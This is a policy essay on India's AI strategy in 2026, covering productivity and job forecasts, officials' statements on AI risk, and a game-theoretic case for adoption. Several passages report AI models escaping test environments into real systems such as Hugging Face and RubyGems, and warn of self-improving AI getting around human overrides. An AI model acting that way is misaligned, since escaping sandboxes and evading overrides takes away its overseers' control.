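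Small firms will be harder to reach than large ones. More than a third of India's non-farm workers are self-employed, and most of these hire nobody. They earned ₹427 a day on average, which leaves little to spend on software. Of the self-employed who do hire, 87% have fewer than ten workers. The economist Chiranjib Sen argued in The India Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and India’s Industrial Strategy* (2026) that profit-seeking companies will go first to prosperous customers, such as big farmers. He wanted local governments and non-profit groups to develop applications for everybody else.

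Bhashini, MeitY's language project, is a partial answer. It lets people use digital services by speaking their own language into a cheap phone, so they don't need to read or know English. It does not help with mainly physical work, such as transplanting rice or laying bricks, where large gains would need machines. Krishnan's call in December 2026 for an early move into robotics, which IANS reported, at least addresses that need.

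### Faster code and finished software

Software is the Indian industry with the clearest numbers on what AI does to output. NITI Aayog's figure of 10–20% comes from the consultancy BCG, which observed more than 35 pilot projects at its clients. The gains varied by stage:

- 15–25% in writing code, documenting it and testing it
- 0–10% in working out what the client needs and in deploying the finished product
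- 50–60% overall for simple applications, such as a dashboard that displays a company's data

BCG's analysts expected productivity gains of less than 10% in running networks and other infrastructure. The clients in these pilots had presumably chosen projects where AI looked promising, and BCG sells advice on adopting it, so the results may be too high for 2025. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the results may be too low for 2026.

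The difference between stages matters more than the exact percentages. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of the time on a project and AI makes it twice as fast. The whole project then takes only 20% less time, because handling clients' changes and installing the system take as long as before. The saving is smaller still if the extra code needs more review. A company that counts lines of code or proposed changes will therefore see a much larger gain than one that counts finished software. Only the software that customers use and pay for matters for GDP.

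Customer service may be easier to speed up, since a single call has fewer stages than a software project. NITI Aayog cites a Stanford study in which support staff with AI assistance became more productive, customers were happier, fewer staff left and nobody lost a job. It also cites Klarna, a Swedish payments company that started hiring people again after admitting that relying only on chatbots had lowered the quality of its work. Both cases support Krishnan's view that AI will need people alongside it, though they involved AI from a few years ago.

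### The official job forecasts

Before the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Krishnan said in The Federal's *AI Impact Summit* that India might lose about 2 million jobs to AI but would gain 4 million others, so "net-net, more jobs will be created". He has relied on the *Roadmap for Job Creation* for this claim.

The forecast does not support that subtraction. NITI Aayog published two alternative futures for 2031:

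| | 2023 | 2031 if India does not adapt | 2031 if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology jobs | 7.5–8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
| Customer service jobs | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |

In NITI Aayog's roadmap, India loses 1.5 to 2 million technology jobs in one scenario and gains 2 to 2.5 million in the other. The 4 million that Krishnan mentioned is about the difference between the two, though a foreword to the roadmap also refers to "up to 4 million new opportunities". He was right that the better scenario has more jobs overall. But NITI Aayog describes the worse one as business as usual, and the better one depends on a national programme of training and research that it was asking the government to set up.

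The technology forecast follows largely from two assumptions. NITI Aayog expects the IT services industry to grow by 3–9% a year, and the price clients pay per full-time worker to rise by 5–8% a year, partly because each worker will do more with AI. Employment grows only if the industry grows faster than the price per worker. With 3% growth and an 8% rise in price, employment would fall by almost 5% a year, from 7.75 million jobs to about 5.8 million after six years. With 9% growth and a 5% rise in price, it would reach about 9.7 million. These results are very close to the published ones.

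Whether AI creates jobs in Indian IT depends mostly on whether clients will order many more programs if each costs less to write. NITI Aayog gives some reasons why they might, including new uses of AI in drug discovery and factory maintenance, and the offices that multinationals such as Walmart and Goldman Sachs are expanding in India. These reasons are plausible, but the range of 3–9% is wide enough to fit almost any answer. NITI Aayog prepared the forecast with BCG and NASSCOM, and its expert council included executives from Infosys, Tech Mahindra and the call-centre company Teleperformance. They know the industry well and stand to benefit from public money for training its workers.

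The roadmap wrongly says that the technology services sector employs 13% of India's workforce. The sector's own headcounts, including customer service, total about 10 million people, or roughly 2% of the about 490 million people with work. The smaller figure supports Krishnan's argument that India as a whole is less exposed, but it also means that a boom in IT alone could do little for national employment.

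### Employment so far

The jobs most exposed to AI were still growing up to 2025. Ahmed and colleagues tracked occupations through seven rounds of the labour force survey, from 2018–19 to 2025, and ranked them using two indices of how far AI can do an occupation's tasks or match the abilities it requires. Among wage earners outside farming, the share of the working-age population in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 0.6 percentage points. The share in the least exposed fifth, which includes building labourers and cleaners, rose by 1.2 to 1.6 points, while the share in the occupations in between hardly rose.

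India added 2.4 million software, database and network professionals over the period. It also added 740,000 keyboard operators, such as typists and data entry clerks, even though AI ought to be able to do their work easily.

This is good evidence against the idea that AI had already caused mass unemployment in India, but weak evidence about what comes next. More than half of the period came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The indices also rely on descriptions of American jobs, and an Indian accountant may do quite different tasks. They match observed AI use fairly well, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.84 with an index of that use, but they do not separate jobs where AI helps the worker from jobs where it replaces the worker.

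The finance ministry's economists looked for an early warning in the United States, where firms adopted AI sooner. They examined monthly employment of non-supervisory workers in professional, business and information services from March 2016 to July 2025, allowing for output, wages, prices and interest rates. After December 2022, employment in these industries rose less for a given amount of economic growth than before. They found no comparable change in the rest of the private sector.

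The economists were careful not to say that AI had caused the change. Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which would affect the same industries at about the same time. Still, the pattern is consistent with firms using AI instead of new staff to meet new demand. If so, workers would miss out on jobs that companies never advertise, and a count of layoffs would not include those jobs.

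Their advice in the Economic Survey 2025-26 was more cautious than Krishnan's. They warned that rapid deployment could raise output while displacing people faster than the economy could absorb them, and that delay could trap firms in low productivity. They wanted the government to control the pace. The danger is greater in India than the formula allows for, because the jobs available to displaced workers are often poor. Agriculture gained about 40 million workers between 2018–19 and 2025, almost all of them self-employed. If a laid-off call-centre worker ends up helping on the family farm, national output rises by much less than the call centre saves.

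### Who gains and who loses

Savings in Indian software may not stay in India. If competing suppliers all write code more cheaply, their clients in New York or London will probably demand lower prices, and India will gain only if those clients order more. Foreign AI developers also take a share of the savings through their fees. The finance ministry's economists worried that foreign firms might no longer need Indian suppliers for most of this work.

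Within India, the likely winners are experienced workers who know an industry and the owners of firms that adopt AI well. Krishnan told The Hindu that IT companies found many coding jobs hard to sustain, but still needed people who understood agriculture or manufacturing well enough to create applications for those sectors. Wages had diverged before AI could have had much effect. Ahmed and colleagues report that between 2018–19 and 2025, median real pay rose 22.6% for professionals and fell about 20% for technicians and associate professionals.

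Beginners have the most to lose. Abhishek Singh, who runs the IndiaAI Mission, said in ThePrint's *Future belongs to the AI-ready, entry-level software jobs will be impacted first* that AI would affect entry-level software jobs first. In October, Rao (2026) was still warning of pressure on routine and entry-level roles in *AI boom promises productivity gains but poses challenges for jobs*. NITI Aayog gives the examples of a junior software tester in Pune and a support agent in Chennai who resets accounts and fixes connections. It thinks AI could already replace the agent. People also gain the experience that companies want in these jobs, so an industry that stops hiring beginners may save money for several years and then run short of experts.

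AI could either reduce or increase the number of call centre jobs in India. Chatbots can answer the simple questions that used to take up much of the staff's time. But software that neutralises accents and translates speech as people talk makes it easier to serve American or European customers from India, and NITI Aayog reports that leading customer service companies are moving jobs there for this reason. Indian workers gain these jobs at the expense of workers elsewhere, and the gain lasts only as long as a person with translation software is better or cheaper than an AI voice agent.

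Women's jobs are 15–35% more exposed than men's on average, depending on the index, and workers aged 24 to 35 are slightly more exposed than the workforce as a whole. Maharashtra, Karnataka and Telangana, which have large technology and finance industries, are among the most exposed states, while Bihar and Uttar Pradesh are among the least. Poor states will avoid most of the losses in office work, but they will also miss most of the gains unless the applications for farms and clinics succeed.

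Krishnan proposes retraining the people who lose out, but the record so far is mixed. An internship programme that the industry runs with Microsoft has enrolled 1.86 million undergraduates, but few finish it, according to NITI Aayog. In February 2026 Parliament heard that India's AI workforce would double to 1.25 million in three years, according to Down To Earth's *AI jobs* (2026). That would add about 600,000 AI workers, less than half the number of technology jobs that India would lose in NITI Aayog's business-as-usual case.

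## The September 2026 statement and the warnings around it

Krishnan had argued for AI's productivity gains since early 2025. The new part of his reported statement in September 2026 was about existential risk. Ten days earlier, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that reached more than 100 million people overnight. India's finance minister had since cited the resignation in a speech.

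### A resignation and a call to slow down

Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

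A self-improving AI would do the research needed to build a more capable successor, which would then do the same. If each round took less time than the last, people would have less time to check each new system. Coxon predicted superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire real power. He said some people who develop AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

He also explained why the companies carry on. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported his view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood it well but believed they had to build superintelligence first because no rival would be as careful. If rival companies all sincerely believe this, they will keep building even if each would prefer that everybody slowed down.

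Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed some of the claims. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. He put the chance that AI kills everybody within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that the more senior the employees were, the more they worried.

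Both know the systems well, and it is hard to see what they gained by alarming investors a few weeks before Anthropic hoped to sell shares to the public. Hubinger's percentage should be treated with more caution. Nolan also cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10% chance when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second figure should have been lower than the first, and the respondents evidently had no settled number in mind.

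That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, which made the warnings easier to believe.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow down. AI could be capable within six to twelve months of leading a swarm that takes over the internet, he warned, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). He thought that an extra year or two for work on alignment would greatly reduce the risk. He made several proposals:

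1. Frontier developers give outside evaluators continuous access to their work, much as if they were employees.
2. The US government waives antitrust law where necessary, so that American developers can agree on safety standards.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so that developers in China and elsewhere do not speed up while American ones slow down.

Anthropic was already planning to carry out the first proposal on its own, giving evaluators desks, badges and laptops, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised something similar. India has no leading developer that could admit evaluators and no say over American antitrust law, so it could help only with the third proposal, as one of the coordinating democratic governments.

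### Warnings from the finance ministry

Officials in India's finance ministry had begun to talk about autonomous AI before Coxon resigned. On 7 August, V. Anantha Nageswaran, the government's chief economic adviser, told a financial technology festival in New Delhi that AI agents had recently acted autonomously, which made safety and security important alongside productivity. He said that people generally do not pay attention to risks until they become real, and that the financial sector would not have time to react later, according to IANS's *CEA Nageswaran urges proactive AI safeguards in financial sector amid rising adoption* (2026).

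He was talking about financial stability, not extinction. An agent that grants credit or moves money can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anybody notices, and banks that use the same model may make the same mistake at once. But his reason for acting early applies even more strongly to an existential catastrophe, after which nobody could react. That reason is also a better basis for policy on frontier models than the Guidelines' preference for empirical evidence of harm.

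Nageswaran was less sure than Krishnan about the benefits. He said a balanced assessment of AI's costs and benefits would have to wait until the enthusiasm in financial markets had subsided. "We should not lose what we already have," he said, warning firms not to let the temptation of productivity gains weaken their safeguards in the meantime.

Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman went further on 11 September, the day before Amodei's call. Speaking at the Global Fintech Fest in Mumbai, she referred to the Anthropic researcher's fear that self-improving AI would end up killing humans, and asked whether the warning deserved close examination. She said she did not want to cause alarm, according to The Hitavada's *Nirmala urges AI guardrails, industry platform as technology goes global* (2026). But she said society would have to deal with "AI going rogue" unless safeguards arrived quickly and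 kept up with the technology. She called this an "unsustainable distribution of risk".

This is probably the best argument any Indian official made that month. A developer that takes a chance on a dangerous model keeps the profits if all goes well, but if it goes badly enough, the developer can lose no more than it owns, and everyone else bears the rest of the damage. Developers will therefore tend to take more risk than the public would choose, even if they estimate the danger correctly. The argument holds whether the chance of extinction is 10% or a small fraction of that.

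Most of her remedies addressed a different problem. She wanted regulators, company boards and senior managers to understand where AI is in use, what decisions it influences, what data it relies on and what could happen if it failed. She wanted decisions with more serious consequences to be easier to review, explain and appeal. She also wanted closer scrutiny of riskier uses before and after deployment.

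A bank's board can do all of this for its loan-approval software, but it cannot inspect how Anthropic or OpenAI trains a model. The summer's break-ins happened in the developers' own tests, which no bank supervises. Scrutiny before deployment would also come too late to prevent the danger Coxon described if a developer used an unreleased model to build its successor.

Sitharaman's one international proposal was a shared platform through which Indian technology companies could speak to foreign governments and regulators. It would mainly help the companies deal with licensing rules abroad, earn money from their patents and enter new markets, though they would also share cybersecurity practices. The platform could also press for safety standards on frontier models, since its members will depend on those models, but she did not present it that way.

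### The telecom regulator on human control

On 14 September Anil Kumar Lahoti, who chairs the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India, described more practical ways to control AI. Phone companies already use AI to forecast demand and find faults, and their networks are becoming more autonomous. In The Pioneer's *AI offers huge opportunity, but safeguards, human oversight essential* (2026), Lahoti said the companies should assess the risks, test models before deployment and log the systems' decisions. He also said people should be able to override a wrong decision quickly, and services should continue if the AI fails.

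For example, software that looks for scam calls will sometimes flag a legitimate business as a fraudster and cut off its phone lines, so the business needs a way to have the decision reviewed. Lahoti wanted such systems to have suitable thresholds, safeguards and a review process.

These measures are useful, and operators could adopt many of them without a new law, but they depend on the override working. That is a fair assumption for a program that allocates network capacity, but the fear about frontier systems is that a capable enough model would get around the override. Better logs might provide early evidence of this if the model could not alter them.

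Lahoti warned regulators against writing overly prescriptive rules and against leaving new technology unregulated until problems emerge. He preferred to regulate by outcomes and risks.

### What Business Today reported

On the afternoon of 18 September, Business Today reported Krishnan's views. In the headline and summary, it attributed to him the positions that AI's existential risk is real, that India must harness the productivity gains, and that the government's position on regulation is evolving. It added that the government was considering AI governance groups and also focusing on the technology's benefits.

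These are the magazine's words, not direct quotations, so it would be a mistake to read much into a single word such as "real". It is also unclear what question Krishnan was answering, which matters because volunteering that AI could end humanity is a stronger statement than agreeing that the risk exists when asked about the week's news.

The venue is uncertain too. Krishnan had given a keynote the day before at SEMICON India, a semiconductor conference in New Delhi, but the speech in Business Standard's *India key country for future of semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) was about chip production, supply chains and financial support from state governments, with nothing about AI risk. He could have spoken to a reporter there or somewhere else. Business Today listed Pax Silica, a US-led supply chain initiative, among the article's keywords, so it may have come up in the same conversation.

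### What it means to call the risk real

Krishnan's job is to promote AI, so he has little professional reason to exaggerate its dangers, which gives his reported admission some weight. But it was easy to make that week, because the finance minister had already discussed the possibility in public and the head of a leading AI company had asked his own industry to slow down.

The admission does not commit the government to any action, since a secretary cannot bind his minister. But MeitY can no longer easily dismiss the danger as science fiction if the AI Safety Institute asks for money to test whether models resist shutdown.

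The response that Krishnan's statement would justify depends on how likely he thinks the catastrophe is, and the report's headline and summary contain no estimate. India has roughly 1.4 billion people, so a 0.1% chance of human extinction would mean 1.4 million expected Indian deaths, and Hubinger's 10% would mean 140 million. Someone who accepted either figure could reasonably call the risk real, but the lower one would justify a well-funded testing laboratory and probably a good deal more, while the higher one would justify treating AI roughly as governments treat nuclear weapons.

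The reported position has no time scale either. Amodei's swarm could become possible between March and September 2027, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers a decade. The government's AI Governance and Economic Group has to draw up a ten-year plan for deploying AI. The danger falls within that period on Hubinger's estimate, but on Amodei's it could arrive before Parliament has debated a bill.

It is also unclear what Krishnan thinks would cause the catastrophe. Coxon and Amodei were mainly worried about losing control of AI that improves itself. But on 10 September Anthropic had also reported blocking people from using its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons. Krishnan's warnings in July were about attackers who use AI, so he may have had this kind of misuse in mind.

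The remedy depends on the cause. India could guard against people who want to make a pathogen by requiring companies to screen users and report suspicious requests, and by tightening control over laboratory supplies. These measures would not help much against a system that its own developer could not stop. Guarding against such a system would require tests during training, secure places to run them and somebody with the power to halt the work, almost all of it outside India.

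Acknowledging existential risk does not by itself show that MeitY was preparing any measure against it. Officials often acknowledge a danger before they have a policy for it.

### The duty to capture the gains

The demand that India harness AI's productivity gains was the least new of the three positions and the closest to existing policy. The government was already paying for computing power, training and Indian-language models, and Krishnan had recommended AI for health, farming and finance all year. The demand, as reported, included no new funding or target.

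A government that feels it must have AI's productivity gains needs to stay on good terms with the country that supplies the models, or build its own, as the American restrictions in June showed. The need for access also weakens India's position if it ever wants to refuse a model on safety grounds, because it would be giving up something it had called essential.

The wording does not specify who should receive the gains or how quickly. It also does not indicate how large a gain the government would give up for safety. Nageswaran came closer to an answer when he said that efficiency should not undermine financial stability, but he did not discuss what that would mean outside finance.

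### A position that is still evolving

The third position accurately describes the previous nine months. In December 2025 Krishnan said the government did not want to get in the way of innovation and would favour "enabling pieces of regulation", according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025). He added that the government would act if AI caused harm. By 3 July 2026 he thought the time for a separate law was "getting right", The Pioneer reported.

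"Evolving" is therefore vaguer than what Krishnan had told reporters in July. MeitY had not necessarily retreated, since he may have left the announcement to his minister, or Business Today may have shortened his answer. But the word alone does not show whether the government was moving towards a statute or another set of guidelines.

Even a statute might have little to do with the first position, since neither Vaishnaw nor Krishnan cited existential risk as a reason for one in June or July. A law aimed at existential risk would need to regulate models before release, for example by requiring developers to share their safety tests with the government before selling a model in India.

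### One governance group or several

The 2025 Guidelines proposed a single AI Governance Group to coordinate policy, and MeitY set up such a body in April 2026 under a slightly different name. In its summary, Business Today wrote that the government was "considering building a AI Governance Groups". The plural may be an editing error, since it does not match the singular article.

If the plural is right, the simplest explanation is that Krishnan was describing the two bodies MeitY had created in April, the governance group and its expert committee, and that the magazine mistook them for new proposals. He was the convener of one and the chair of the other.

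Another possibility is a group for each sector. MeitY had left every regulator out of the April body, and a group for finance or telecommunications could bring them in. Sector groups would also fit what Sitharaman and Lahoti had just recommended, which was scrutiny close to where people use AI. But coordination would be weaker, because frontier models do not belong to any one sector and each group could reasonably assume that another was overseeing them.

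A formal order listing members and tasks would settle the question. Without one, the plural is not enough evidence that the government had changed its design.

### Jaishankar at the United Nations

Later that month, Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar told a meeting of Global South countries in New York, held during the UN General Assembly, that AI must not create new divides (Hindustan Times, *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South*, 23 September 2026). The Global South broadly means the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

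A few days later he and Greece's foreign minister, George Gerapetritis, chaired a session on AI, international security and the sea. In IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026), Jaishankar said AI could improve search and rescue, help countries respond to disasters and identify suspicious activity. It could also help attackers scout targets, find weaknesses and mount cyber operations against ships, communication networks and undersea infrastructure.

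His most serious point was that as maritime systems become more autonomous, it becomes harder to establish who did something and who is accountable, and people have less time to decide. If an underwater drone damaged a data cable between two hostile countries, the cable's owner would not be able to tell whether the other government ordered the attack, a criminal group carried it out, or the drone malfunctioned. If both navies had systems that respond automatically, they might be exchanging fire before either government knew what had happened. Between countries with nuclear weapons, this could end in catastrophe even if every machine worked roughly as designed.

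In response, Jaishankar proposed international law, including the UN Charter and the law of the sea, along with greater transparency, technical cooperation and measures to build confidence between states. These are standard tools for preventing accidental wars, but they apply to governments and would do little to restrain a private company in California.

He also cited the New Delhi Declaration from the recent summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia. He said its members want democratic access to AI resources, secure and trustworthy systems, investment in human capabilities, and AI that serves growth and social good. He listed access first, which is understandable because India had nearly lost some of its access in June.

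Because India belongs to BRICS and takes part in Pax Silica, it could be a useful go-between if Washington and Beijing ever discussed slowing down together, as Amodei wanted. China had rejected his call, according to a headline in The Pioneer on 14 September, so there was little to mediate yet. In IANS's account, Jaishankar did not take up the idea.

### Where the officials differed

| Official | Main danger discussed | Response |
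|---|---|---|
| Nageswaran, 7 August | Autonomous agents and financial instability | Act before the risks materialise |
| Sitharaman, 11 September | Failures that spread through finance, and AI "going rogue" | Closer scrutiny of riskier uses, with people and institutions responsible |
| Lahoti, 14 September | Wrong decisions, network failures and fraud | Tests, decision logs and a human override |
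| Krishnan, reported 18 September | Existential risk | Position evolving, with governance groups under consideration |
| Jaishankar, late September | Unequal access, attacks at sea and escalation | International law, cooperation and shared access |

All five wanted India to use AI, and none is on record that month as asking for a halt to frontier development. They disagreed mostly about which danger deserved attention. Only Sitharaman and Krishnan addressed the danger that had made Coxon resign. Krishnan reportedly accepted that it was real, while Sitharaman more cautiously asked whether somebody should examine it. But she sits in the Cabinet, and she gave a reason why the government should not leave the matter to the companies.

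They also differed on urgency. Nageswaran and Sitharaman argued that safeguards had to come quickly. Lahoti worried as much about overly detailed rules as about late ones. Krishnan's ministry would have to draft any general AI law, and his reported position was the least definite about what should happen next.

Sitharaman and Business Today also relate safety to economic benefit differently. In the magazine's headline, the risk is real "but" India must have the gains, which suggests a trade-off. Sitharaman said efficiency and safety should not compete, and that well-designed institutions would make each strengthen the other. This is plausible in banking, where customers avoid a bank they do not trust, but less so for an AI developer in a race, which may lose customers to a faster rival long before carelessness does any visible harm.

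The April group was the obvious place to work out these differences, but neither Lahoti's regulator nor the foreign ministry was a member. The foreign ministry would have to negotiate for India if governments ever tried to jointly slow AI development.

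## Whether the two claims fit together, the debate of autumn 2026

Krishnan's two claims do not contradict each other, since one describes a danger and the other recommends a policy. But someone who thinks AI could end humanity needs a reason to encourage 1.4 billion people to use more of it, and the headline and summary that Business Today published on 18 September contain no such reason.

### A case for holding both

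The best reason available is probably the following. It is a reconstruction, and Krishnan might not put it this way:

1. The danger comes mainly from building frontier models, because a few companies are making AI more capable faster than anybody is learning to control it.
2. India builds none of the leading models.
3. If Indians stopped using these models, the companies would go on building them at nearly the same pace, so the danger would hardly fall.
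4. Indians would lose whatever the models could have done for their clinics, farms and offices.
5. India should therefore use the models, while pressing the companies and their governments to take more care.

If villagers living below somebody else's dam think it may burst, refusing to buy its electricity would leave them in the dark and in just as much danger. They would do better to keep buying the electricity and demand an inspection.

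The argument is strongest for loss of control, which would probably begin in a developer's laboratory. It is weaker for misuse, because a criminal in India could use a foreign model to plan a cyberattack or design a pathogen. Even then, companies can block dangerous requests while everyone else keeps using the model.

India may not stay out of model-building for ever. In *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?*, a column for China's state-run Global Times, Lan (2026) cited Indian media reports that the IndiaAI Mission had produced its first series of general-purpose models, Chariot-1. That does not put India at the frontier. Two months earlier, Ajay Kumar wrote in Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) that India did not yet have frontier capability and that development and productivity were its more immediate needs.

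### Analysts who put adoption first

Amitabh Kant, who used to run NITI Aayog and was India's chief negotiator at the G20, made the economic half of this case in July. According to Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race*, he thought India should try to use AI better than anyone else in health care, education, manufacturing and city-building, and that it didn't need to build the largest model. "You have to be a champion of some nodes," he said, meaning the parts of the supply chain where India has natural strengths, such as its engineers, its data and data centres that run on renewable energy.

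Analysts took a similar view when they told CNA in October that adoption was India's more immediate concern. So did Rudra Chaudhuri of the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, who said in Webindia123's *India poised to become global model for large-scale AI adoption* (2026) that India could deploy the technology across many sectors. "More immediate" refers to timing, so the analysts could still think the frontier is the greater danger.

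In *India's AI opportunity lies beyond the race for bigger models*, Prabhu and Mathur (2026) wanted India to compete but saw little value in becoming the second-best version of what others had already built. They noted that OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts and can learn what a chair is from a few examples. They wanted Indian scientists to find out how the brain learns with so little power and so few examples. But if the scientists succeeded, powerful AI would become much cheaper to build, and governments would find it harder to track who was building it.

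Chiranjib Sen disagrees most clearly with this group. He wrote in The India Forum that companies were creating superintelligent models without enough regard for safety, and that it would be unwise for India to "sleepwalk into AI adoption". He thought AI's promoters used fear to make adoption look inevitable.

### A worked example

Whether the reconstructed argument succeeds depends on how much danger India's use adds. Let one unit be 1% of India's output in a year. Suppose that adopting AI is worth 2.5 units to India, and that a catastrophe would cost it 10,000 units, or a century of output. These numbers are only illustrative. Adoption pays for India as long as:

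**added risk × 10,000 < 2.5**

Adoption is therefore worthwhile as long as it adds less than 0.025 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The total chance does not matter here, so someone who put it at 10% could still favour adoption if nearly all of that risk would remain without India as a customer.

Suppose that 40 countries face the same choice and that each one's adoption adds 0.01 points to the risk of catastrophe. A country that adopts gains 2.5 units and adds 1 unit to its own expected losses, for a net gain of 1.5. But a catastrophe would hit all 40 countries, so each also bears the risk added by the others. If all 40 adopt, the risk rises by 0.4 points, which raises each country's expected losses by 40 units.

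| | India adopts | India abstains |
|---|---|---|
| The other 39 adopt | 2.5 − 40 = −37.5 | −39 |
| The other 39 abstain | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 | 0 |

India is better off adopting, no matter what other countries do. The same is true of every other country, but if they all adopt, each ends up 37.5 units worse off than if none had. The race between AI companies that Coxon described has the same structure.

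An argument can therefore be right for India and disastrous if every country follows it. India would gain nothing by abstaining alone, since it would then get the worst result in the table. But it has a strong interest in an agreement with the other countries, and it should not judge adoption only by whether India benefits. If India counted the harm to all 40 countries, the most risk it could justify adding would fall from 0.025 points to 0.000625.

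Such an agreement could be much weaker than a ban. Suppose each country gives up 0.5 units by buying only models that outsiders have tested, and this halves the risk it adds. If India does this alone, it gives up 0.5 units and gains 0.5, so it has no particular reason to do it. If all 40 countries do it, each gives up 0.5 and gains 20. In this example, they would do even better if they all abstained, but governments are much more likely to agree on tests.

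The gain is the best understood input, but estimates of it range from under 1% of GDP to 8 or 9%. The result also depends on how long the gain lasts. If AI raised output by 2.5% every year for a century, the gain would be 250 units, and adoption would be worthwhile up to an added risk of 2.5 percentage points. But most people value their lives far more than their earnings, and extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, so 10,000 units is probably much too low an estimate of the loss.

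Nobody knows the added risk even roughly. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was not unreasonable but that nobody really knew how to estimate it (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026, *The men building AI want us to fear it*). One country's contribution is even harder to estimate. India might even lower the risk, for instance if its customers favoured the more careful developers or found faults that the developers then fixed.

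### Money from Indian users

Customers' spending on AI might be helping to pay for more powerful models. AI companies train new models with money from customers and investors, so a large market can help fund frontier AI development even if it builds no frontier models itself.

Yadav (2026) argued in *The fable lesson* that India was too important for any global AI company to ignore, as the largest market for AI users and developers after the United States and China. He cited a report that 41% of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26% in China and 19% in the United States. If companies need India this much, it is hard to argue that its business makes no difference to them.

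But most Indian users seem to pay little or nothing. Basu's *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* (2026) reports that 3.5% of Indian firms were paying for AI tools, compared with 23.1% in the United States. Major AI companies had issued an estimated $320 billion in bonds in 2026 by mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026). If Indian firms had stopped paying that autumn, the AI companies would probably have continued much as before. This reply will weaken as Indian firms start to pay, and investors may already be lending against the revenue they expect from a billion internet users.

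India may contribute more as a host than as a customer. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven*, from October 2026, describes a data centre boom driven partly by a 20-year tax holiday and state concessions on land, power and duties. Yet much of the country's computing capacity goes unused, even at subsidised prices. Foreign companies will presumably take up some of the new capacity, and they could train models on it as well as run them.

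The reconstructed argument justifies using AI but not subsidising the people who build it. A government that took existential risk seriously could keep its adoption policy and still ask what the companies do in the data centres it helps to pay for.

### Failures that cross borders

An AI model's failure can harm India even if India neither built nor bought the model. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (MK, 2026) also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of free software components, two months earlier. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had got into real organisations' systems.

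These cases are a good reason for India to care how foreign developers run their tests, but not a reason to stop using AI. An Indian company with no AI subscription could still download a software component that an escaped model had tampered with.

Some failures do more harm as adoption grows. In August 2026, Lalitagauri Kulkarni noted in Business Standard (*Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns*) that the Reserve Bank had identified AI as a new operational risk. Kulkarni was concerned about the institutions that run India's instant payment system, telecom networks and hospitals. An outage that once inconvenienced a few programmers can delay surgery if a hospital has replaced its records staff with a model.

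The 2.5 units in the example should therefore be counted after subtracting such losses. Backup systems and a second supplier can reduce the losses at moderate cost, though neither would help in a worldwide catastrophe.

### A regulator that depends on foreign models

The reconstructed argument ends with India pressing developers to take more care, but this is harder for a country that cannot do without their products. The more hospitals and banks rely on a model, the less believable it is that the government would ban it.

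The American restrictions in June showed how exposed India was. Kulkarni writes in Business Standard that Anthropic suspended access to the two models altogether, then restored it to more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions in less than two weeks. Indian customers had to rely on assurances.

Krishnan answered in July that India had no choice but to build domestic capacity, The Pioneer reported. Yadav thought chasing the frontier would be a mistake because India lacks the computing power and has no chip industry to supply it. He preferred buying from several companies and countries. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, reached a similar conclusion from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates. Joshi considers complete independence unrealistic for most countries but thinks they do not have to depend on the United States or China.

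Buying from several suppliers would let a regulator refuse one unsafe model without shutting down a hospital. This is less useful if the best suppliers are all American and Washington restricts them together. Saket Dandotia, whose start-up was affected by the June restrictions, told Yadav's readers that diversification "buys time, but it does not buy independence".

Chinese models are cheaper but have their own problems. In Business Standard's *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (2026), the economist Nitin Desai wrote that one Chinese model refused to tell him what happened in Tiananmen in 1989. He also described a test in which another Chinese model gave balanced political answers in English and pro-China ones in Chinese.

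Building a frontier model would solve the dependence problem but undermine the original argument, since India would then be one of the countries creating the danger. Less capable models that are still good enough for a hospital or a tax office would give India some independence and avoid this difficulty.

### Extinction and present harms

Some Indian writers distrusted the warnings because of who was giving them. Prasannarajan, in *Alarmist Intelligence*, described Amodei's call as "doomerism" and complained that the technology's creators still saw themselves as the only people fit to set its limits. If officials focus on the fears of a few American executives, they may neglect clerks who have lost their jobs or women who appear in faked videos.

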